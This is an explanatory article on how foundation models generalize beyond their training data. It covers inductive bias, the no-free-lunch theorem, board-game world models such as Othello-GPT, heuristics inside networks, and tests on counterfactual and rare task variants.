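# How foundation models generalize beyond their training data: what people expect and what tests of inductive bias show

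## What it means to generalize beyond the training data

In machine learning, generalization is how a model handles inputs it was not trained on. A spam filter trained on last year's mail generalizes when it sorts this morning's. When a model has only one job, engineers can estimate how well it generalizes by holding back some examples of that job and scoring the model on them. This is harder with foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term for models, such as GPT-3, that learn from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The same model may draft letters, explain a tax rule and write code, and no set of tests covers everything a user might ask of it. Anyone who gives it an untested task is guessing how it will generalize. The report also points out that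 every adapted version inherits the original model's flaws.

### Learning by predicting the next token

A large language model is a foundation model for text. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and given any sequence, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a generative model as a function of this kind, from sequences to probabilities over next tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions in the text. At a single position, the penalty is about 0.11 if the right token had a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it had 0.5, and 4.6 if it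 had 0.01. The penalty includes no separate term for grammar, arithmetic or geography, so if a model learns them, it is because they help it predict the next token.

There are two common ways to adapt the model afterwards. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, which changes the parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged, but the user puts examples into the prompt, which shifts the model's predictions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes both as ways to turn a small dataset into a prediction function, a rule that gives an output for every input, including those not in the dataset. On this view, a foundation model is itself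 a learner, and we can ask what sort of function it tends to return.

A model can learn quite different functions from the same data depending on whether the data is in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One experiment used sentences about invented celebrities, some of whom appeared only with the name first and the description second. The model then had to pick the name given the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the dataset, it was almost never right, because it chose names that had been in the answer position during training, whatever the question. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and it closed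 when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the data and added these to the fine-tuning set.

Ghosh and colleagues got a different ranking. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, each with a precise grammar, and checked whether a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language the models had been taught. On other languages, the two modes did equally well, but both did well only when the new language was close to the taught one. So neither mode generalizes better in every case, and a claim about how a model generalizes is incomplete unless it includes how the model was adapted.

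### The training, test and deployment distributions

A distribution is a range of inputs and how often each one occurs. The model learned from the training distribution, evaluators score it on the test distribution, and people use it on the deployment distribution, which is the one that matters to them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write the ordinary test score as the sum over questions x of p(x) · t(x, f(x)). The term p(x) is the share of question x in the test, f(x) is the model's answer, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 95% of English questions right and 60% of Icelandic ones. On a test that is 90% English and 10% Icelandic, it scores 91.5%. If its users ask 40% of their questions in English and the rest in Icelandic, they get correct answers only 74% of the time, because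 p(x) is different even though the model's answer to each question is the same.

People choose what to ask a general-purpose model, and may choose based on what they believe about it. If Icelandic speakers hear of the 91.5% figure and bring the model more of their work, its accuracy in use drops again. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of questions that are x when people choose what to ask model f.

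The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and that they also struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A mismatch between test and use does not by itself make a system perform worse. A pocket calculator, for example, is just as accurate on sums its makers never tried. Whether a shift reduces a model's performance depends on which rule the model learned from its training data, and the data seldom determine which rule that is.

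### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

A learner sees three examples, in which input 1 gives output 1, input 2 gives 2, and input 3 gives 4. One rule that fits them is to double the output each time, which gives 8 for input 4. Another is to add 1, then 2, then 3, which gives 7. At input 10, the two rules give 512 and 46. Adding c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) to either rule, where n is the input and c is any number, produces more rules that fit, because the extra term is zero at inputs 1, 2 and 3. At input 4 the term equals 6c, so a suitable c can make the output any number. Checking these rules on inputs 1 to 3 can't distinguish between them.

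A learner that answers 8 has used something that was not in the data, its inductive bias. The term is neutral and means the kinds of function a learner tends to pick when many fit the data.

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed why nobody should expect a learner that has no bias and relies only on the data. The result is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. If any two learning algorithms are scored only on inputs outside their training data, then, loosely speaking, each does better than the other on the same number of possible target functions. If every target counts equally, all algorithms have the same average error on those inputs.

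In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule must fix a guess for each of seven possible pasts, including the empty one, so there are 128 possible rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, for an average error rate of 1/2. This is because, whatever the guess on a given morning, one outcome makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each pattern of hits and misses belongs to exactly one history. Averaged over all eight histories, expecting tomorrow to be like today therefore does no better than expecting the opposite.

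There is therefore no universal learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep this conclusion but drop the averaging. In their version, any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. A bias is unavoidable, and any bias will make an algorithm do badly in some situation.

How well an algorithm does in practice depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. The No Free Lunch theorems therefore don't imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice, and Wolpert never claimed that they were. His later retrospective, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), explicitly denies that the theorems recommend counting all problems equally. But he insists that the alignment between an algorithm and its problems is an assumption. Most practitioners use cross-validation, which means choosing the algorithm with the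 smallest error on held-back data. On Wolpert's account, without some assumption about the problems, they have no formal ground for preferring this to choosing the one with the largest error.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has the burden of proof backwards. Counting all histories equally assumes a universe in which past data have no bearing on the next case, and they see no reason to start from that assumption. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. This makes the bias explicit, and they consider a guarantee relative to the chosen set a good justification.

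In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems are nothing like the average case in the no free lunch theorem. They measure the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Almost all strings are complex, since at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. The researchers also found that GPT-3 gave far higher probability to number sequences generated by simple rules, and that untrained GPT models with random parameters also favoured simpler sequences. If the data are simple and the learner favours simplicity, one general learner can do well on many unrelated problems. Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments of this type merely assume which problems occur.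 Goldblum and colleagues also make such an assumption, but they support it with measurements.

Even so, a bias toward simplicity does not determine which answer to expect in the example above, because doubling and adding one more each time are both simple. The bias can also differ within a single model, depending on whether it learns through fine-tuning or in context. Ghosh and colleagues correlated the probabilities that the two modes gave to the same strings, and found that they agreed fairly well when the model had only half learned the language but less as it improved. The only way to find out what a particular model will do with a particular kind of data is to test it.

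### States and world models

Judging how a model generalizes requires some idea of which functions would be the right ones, and the notion of a state helps provide it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use a toy world small enough to write out. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1 to 5. At each step the walker calls out left, stay or right and moves accordingly, but cannot step off either end, so left is illegal at position 1 and right is illegal at position 5. The researchers generated sequences of 100 calls, choosing at random among the legal ones, and trained models to predict the next call. The training data contained only the calls, not the positions.

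Thirteen sequences of three calls are legal from the start. With L for left, S for stay and R for right, they lead to these positions:

| Position reached | Sequences that lead there | Legal next calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSS, SRL, RSL, RLS | S, R |
| 2 | SSR, SRS, RSS, RLR, RRL | L, S, R |
| 3 | SRR, RSR, RRS | L, S, R |
| 4 | RRR | L, S, R |

Reaching position 5 takes at least four calls (RRRR). The number of routes grows quickly with the number of calls, and nine four-call routes end at position 3.

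The walker's position is the state, which is whatever determines what can happen next. If the walker is at position 2, it doesn't matter whether the calls so far were SSR or RRL, because the same sequences of calls, of any length, are legal after both. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next calls, so we can't tell them apart by looking only one call ahead. Looking two calls ahead separates 3 from 4, because "right, right" is legal from 3 but not from 4.

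A world model, as these researchers use the term, is a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. Here the states are the five positions, and the rule is to start at 1, add the number of rights and subtract the number of lefts. A function is consistent with the world model if its output depends only on the state. "Is the walker at an even position?" is consistent, but "Was the first call a stay?" is not. There are 8,192 ways to assign a yes or a no to each of the thirteen sequences, and only 16 of them give the same answer to all sequences that end at the same position.

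This is also how world models connect with inductive bias. Suppose a learner has two labelled examples, RRL with yes and SSS with no, and must label SSR. If it labels sequences by their final position, it answers yes, because SSR and RRL both end at 2. If it labels them by whether R appears at least twice, it answers no. Both rules fit the two examples, but only the first always gives the same label to sequences that end in the same state. A learner that had recovered the line would tend to favor rules like the first across many small datasets of this kind.

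The approach requires someone to propose the world model and know the true state of every input. This is possible for a line, a board game or a street map, but nobody has a list of true states for an ordinary conversation.

Researchers have asked three questions about models like these. The first is what people expect of them. Someone who watches a model answer one question revises their belief about how it will do on the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call the rule for this revision the human generalization function, and the model's abilities may not follow it. The second is whether the model's outputs fit one coherent world. If they do, the model should allow the same continuations after SSR as after RRL, and likewise for any other two routes to the same place. The third is what assumptions shape how the model learns something new. The inductive bias probe of Vafa, Chang and colleagues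 tests this by adapting a model to many small datasets and checking whether it extrapolates by state or by something else.

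## 2021 to 2023: board-game models that seemed to know the board

When language models began to solve logic puzzles and write simple code, researchers disagreed about what the models had learned from predicting tokens. Some thought they had learned surface statistics, a long list of correlations that would fail once the inputs changed. Others thought that representing the process behind the sequences helps to predict them, so training on prediction could produce a world model as a by-product. Researchers could test this with board games, because a short program can compute the true state, the position on the board, from the list of moves.

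### Chess and the next-token test

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the moves of up to 200,000 chess games. It started with random parameters and no information about the rules. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands, so "f1 b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. To test the model, they gave it the first part of a game followed by "f1" and took its top prediction as the landing square. If a bishop stands on f1, predicting g1 is an error because bishops move only diagonally, and predicting g2 is an error if a piece of the same colour is already there.

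The researchers used a next-token test, which checks whether a model's top prediction is a legal next step, on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a chess game, with openings that didn't occur in the training data. Given the piece that the player actually moved next, the model trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal landing square 97.7% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on 15,000 games. The researchers also trained versions with a letter for the type of piece before some of the moves, so they could prompt with "N" and check which square the model gave for a knight. The best of these versions always gave a correct square for the type of piece that moved next, and did so 99.6% of the time for other types.

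Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though, because a bishop may have five legal landing squares and a model passes by naming any one of them. When Toshniwal and colleagues took as many top predictions as there were legal squares, only 85.6% of them were legal. They had expected a drop, since people had reasons for the moves in the training games and many legal moves are pointless. A low score may therefore reflect how people play chess rather than a gap in the model's representation of the board. Training on random legal moves removes this ambiguity.

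### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every enclosed disc changes colour. The list of moves shows which tiles are full, but working out the colour of each disc takes some calculation, because a disc can change colour many times.

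In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. One version learned from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the synthetic version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

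To check whether the network had memorized its games, the researchers trained another version on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new version's error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had never seen. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in its training games. But its only input was moves, and it can't have recalled these sequences because they weren't in its training data.

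The researchers then examined the network's activations, the 512 numbers that each layer computes from the sequence so far. A state probe is a small separate predictor trained to output the state from these numbers, in this case whether a given tile is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the activations and the answer, so it can also respond to combinations of activations.

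On the synthetic version, linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong in every layer, while nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of tiles. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network got about 26% wrong, which is a fairer baseline because even random parameters pass on some information about the moves. Most of the improvement therefore came from training.

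### Editing the board inside the network

A probe shows that the board can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information. Li and colleagues tested this by intervention, changing the activations and observing the effect on the predictions.

They took a partial game and chose one tile to change, say E6 from white to black. The rest of the board stayed the same. They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe reported a black disc on E6. The update is

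x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L is the gap between the probe's report and the board they wanted, and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same calculation to change parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed. Later layers also draw on unedited information and can undo the change, so the researchers repeated the edit in each layer from the middle of the network onward. The network then finished its computation and predicted a move.

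If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted an error for every illegal move among those predictions and every legal move missing from them. Predictions made without an edit averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board, and predictions made after the edit averaged 0.12. Each wrong move counts as two errors, because an illegal move in the top N leaves out a legal one, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

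They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the training data can't have contained such boards, and a network that only matched familiar move sequences to familiar replies would be unlikely to get them right.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Whether linear probes worked turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same synthetic network but labelled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. Their linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6% with these labels, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

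Simple algebra shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the activations hold one number m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another number p, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and p are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe for black needs a sum a·m + b·p + c that is positive in both black cases and negative in both white cases. Adding the sums for the two black cases gives 2c, and so does adding those for the two white cases, so c would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe on m and p can therefore separate black from white, although a single weight on m separates "mine" from "yours".

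Nanda and colleagues found other signs that the network uses this coding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and some of the network's heads do so only from every second move, which means from one player's moves. The new coding also made editing simpler. To turn a tile from "yours" into "mine", the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction for that tile to the activations in every layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

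| Edit | Method | Average errors without the edit | Average errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one tile, reachable boards | Repeated small steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one tile, unreachable boards | Repeated small steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip one disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip one disc, second half of the game | Adding a direction | 1.99 | 0.11 |

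Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reported near-perfect edits.

### What a state probe leaves open

A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white would have missed most of what this network represents. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent the state, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

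A probe's success can also mislead, because a sufficiently powerful probe might calculate the board from information about the moves in the network's activations, even if the network doesn't calculate it. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely for Othello-GPT, as does the success of linear probes, which can do very little calculation.

Some evidence also suggests that the network doesn't always use the board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer from which their probes read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. This remained true when the researchers required only 90% of the tiles, or only those that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty tiles are legal moves, so a simpler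 rule may be enough. Yet flipping a tile at this stage still changed the predictions in the right way, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers hypothesize that the network contains several mechanisms for choosing moves, only one of which uses the board.

The next-token test is also limited, because it checks only one move ahead. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and had them generate two moves in a row. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% on two. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the rate for two moves would be only about 0.2%. When GPT-2 was trained from scratch on the championship games, its error rate was 5.6% on one move and 28.1% on two.

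### Bags of heuristics

A heuristic is a partial rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without representing the full state. In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT's internals found many heuristics. One neuron responds when the latest move is A4 and discs already stand on B4 and C4. It shifts the model's representation of the board toward the opponent holding B4, C4 and D4. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also gives wrong results in some positions, which later layers have to correct. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board from many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

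Large language models appear to do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They first located the parts of the network that matter by replacing activations from one problem with activations from another and checking how the answer changed. In each of the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce correct answers.

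They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, or to a first number of a certain size. Each of these heuristics adds a little to the right answer's score, and together they usually make it the highest. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to such a heuristic.

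Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy more on the sums that heuristic applied to than on others. Accuracy on those sums fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it didn't fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer. It fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons for several of the heuristics that applied to a particular sum. With no neurons switched off, the sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant heuristics than the sums it got right, but those heuristics gave the right answer less support.

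Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves, so the method finds patterns that people can recognize. The models also read numbers such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to add digit by digit, and a model that reads single digits might work differently. The researchers think heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves in Othello reliably, but they doubt that any heuristic for arithmetic generalizes to every possible result.

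### Shortcuts to automata

A transformer's architecture is one reason it wouldn't update the board after each move, as a person does. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't use its finished board as the starting point for the next move. Updating move by move would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60 in Othello, and Othello-GPT has eight.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out what such a network can do instead. They studied systems with a finite number of states, in which a fixed rule δ determines the state q(t) after step t from the previous state and the input σ(t) at that step, so q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)). They called a network a shortcut if it gets the states right for sequences of length T with far fewer than T layers.

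They proved that shortcuts always exist. Each input is a function from states to states, and applying two such functions in a row gives another function of the same kind, so a network can combine neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Sixty inputs become 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes six rounds instead of 60. Some systems need even fewer rounds. Two layers are enough to track a walker on a line who stays put when a step would go past the end, however long the line or the walk.

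These constructions can be exactly right on every input of a given length. But the width of the general one grows with the number of states, and Othello has far too many positions for it to be practical. The theorem shows that a model can get the state right without updating it step by step, but it doesn't identify what Othello-GPT computes.

The experiments show that a learned shortcut can fail on sequences unlike those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 systems, using random sequences of 100 inputs with the correct states as targets. For every system, the best of 20 training runs gave more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. In one system, parity, the state is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A transformer can count all the ones at once and then convert the count to odd or even. But if half the inputs are ones, a sequence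 of 100 seldom contains more than 65 of them, so the network has little training in converting higher counts. Accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from one half, and it also fell sharply on longer sequences.

A recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, stayed at 100%. So did transformers that the researchers trained to write out intermediate states and to favour recent tokens. The failures therefore came from the solution the ordinary transformers had learned, which depended on a count that isn't part of the state. The ordinary transformers output the state with near-perfect accuracy on familiar sequences but got it wrong on unfamiliar ones. A state probe that scores 99% on ordinary Othello games could also fail on unfamiliar ones.

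### The reply from interventions, and later tests

Those who think Othello-GPT has a world model can answer that the discovery of heuristics doesn't rule out an internal board. Many small rules may encode the board in the activations, and other rules may then use that encoding to determine the legal moves. In the editing experiments, researchers changed a tile directly in the activations, and the network gave the right moves even for boards that can't occur. This supports the second step but not the first, because the network didn't have to compute the altered board itself. Whether it would compute the right board from an unusual sequence of moves is a separate question, raised by the heuristics and the parity experiments.

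Later studies mostly added evidence that the models represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, so they compared models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, in one version without specifying which activations corresponded. They found the models' representations highly similar and report up to 99% accuracy in this unsupervised matching. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probes, and it does make it unlikely that the findings are an accident of one network or one probe. But models trained on the same games might also share the same heuristics, so similarity can't show how far the representation holds up outside those games.

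In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) varied the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost enclosed discs, and in another it removes the enclosed discs from the board. They trained networks on mixtures of two games, so the same moves could imply different boards. Linear probes could read the board in each game. Directions learned from ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing a network's representation of a variant's board as directions learned from the variant itself.

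A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens that stood for the tiles. The probe directions for the ordinary and scrambled versions had a similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. When the researchers rotated the network's activations partway through an ordinary game, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. What the network had learned about the board therefore depended little on the names of the tiles.

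Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state, and Othello-GPT has one by that definition. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires a model to treat all sequences that lead to the same state alike. Probes and single-tile edits don't test this. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested it in 2024 by scoring Othello models on whether they allow the same continuations after different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

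## 2023 to 2026: when success on a test does not carry over to a variant of it

Most tasks people give a language model, unlike board games, have no true state to compare the model with. In 2023 two groups instead took tasks that models do well, changed a detail that shouldn't matter, and checked whether the scores dropped.

A test score supports predictions about new questions from the same pool. Predictions about other questions need a further assumption, usually that the method used for the original answers works for them too. For example, someone who can add 27 and 62 can presumably add 38 and 45. People form many such expectations by watching other people, and these may not hold for a language model.

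### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected that training a language model to predict Internet text would affect its performance even on other tasks, such as solving a cipher. They expected a model to do better on tasks that often occur in text, and when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but people use some shifts more often than others. People on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. These three shifts are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had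 used, showed it an example, and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its accuracy was at least 50% with a shift of 13, and below 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. If GPT-4 decoded by counting letters, it should have succeeded with a shift of 2 as well as with 1 and 3. The frequency of each shift in C4 doesn't fully explain the results, because 13 is by far the most common shift there, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. But C4 is only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, where the proportions may differ.

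The other tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

The formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web pages contain many examples of it. A further test makes it unlikely that sorting in reverse is just harder than sorting alphabetically. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while the counts for ascending and descending order differ by no more than a factor of 1.5.

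McCoy and colleagues tested how the probability of the answer affects accuracy by keeping the shift at 13 and varying the sentences. They replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words to make very improbable sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the cipher shifts every letter by the same amount.

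They explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose the model is slightly unsure, so the first factor is 0.6 for the right word and 0.4 for a wrong one. If the wrong word is ten times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.6 to 4, and the wrong word gets 87% of the probability. The researchers claim only that a language model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does the calculation inside. Many errors do look that way. For example, when asked to decode a sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait,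 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

The claim is that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones. Most of the experiments used simple prompts. McCoy and colleagues point out that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise its accuracy, so a model that scores 2% may still be able to do the task.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

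In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 familiar tasks and changed a rule in each. For example, they had models add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, run Python programs in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They treat each task as a function of an input and a set of background conditions, such as the number base. Ordinary tests vary only the input, while these variants change the background conditions but keep the general procedure for getting from the input to the answer.

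In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, the same digits stand for 25 and 56, and their sum, 81, is written as 100. Column addition works the same way in both bases, except that in base 9 one carries at nine instead of ten. A model that had learned column addition should therefore do about as well in either base, as long as it understood the instruction. To check that it did, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly.

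GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all generally did worse under the altered rules, and their arithmetic accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap in bases 9, 11 and 16, but the improvement was levelling off at that number of examples.

The altered tasks may be harder for anyone, and Wu and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for every task. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, the opposite of what this kind of difficulty would produce, since base 16 needs six extra digits and sums in base 8 are longer still. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Similarly, GPT-4 placed chords on a retuned guitar best when the tuning was a popular alternative.

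On most altered tasks the models did better than chance, so the results don't show that they were only reciting. Models with higher scores on the normal version of a task usually had higher scores on the altered version too. An ordinary test therefore still helps to rank models, even where it badly overstates how well they will do on a variant. One exception was GPT-4, which was the most accurate at working out positions from compass directions but also lost the most accuracy when the researchers changed the directions.

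*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects to Wu and colleagues calling these tasks "counterfactual", because a strict counterfactual requires first inferring something hidden from what happened. For example, if a customer paid 12 euros for packs of pens at 3 euros each, one must infer that they bought four packs to work out what the purchase would have cost at 4 euros each. Switching to base 9 requires no such inference. GPT-4o's accuracy was 68.6% on word problems that required this inference and 93.1% on problems that only changed a condition. The correction to the name is fair, but it doesn't weaken the original finding, because the models had failed on the easier kind of change.

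### Reasoning models and unfamiliar programming languages

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Most of the gap in performance between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1-preview joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

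Nearly perfect scores on both versions could hide a remaining difference, though, so the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters. o1-preview was then clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. In the cipher task, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with 13 when the answer was unlikely. Accuracy in the cipher task also still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Even where accuracy was equal, o1-preview sometimes generated far more intermediate text for the rare version of a task.

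Changing the prompt can recover some of the accuracy lost on a variant without changing the model. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method that writes general instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. The effect was uneven. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved and GPT-4o got worse.

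The gap is much larger when models must write their answers in a rare programming language. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. They were then asked for the same programs in five languages that hobbyists invented largely as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. Each language can in principle express any program that Python can, and the prompt included its full documentation.

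The best score in any of them was 11.2%. With a single attempt at each problem, the models solved only the easiest, such as adding two numbers. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. Letting a model run its program, see the errors and try again up to five times helped a little more.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop to unfamiliarity, and use the number of public code repositories labelled with each language to show how rare these languages are. Python has 684,596. Their own figures suggest that rarity is only part of the explanation:

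| Language | Labelled repositories | Best score with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

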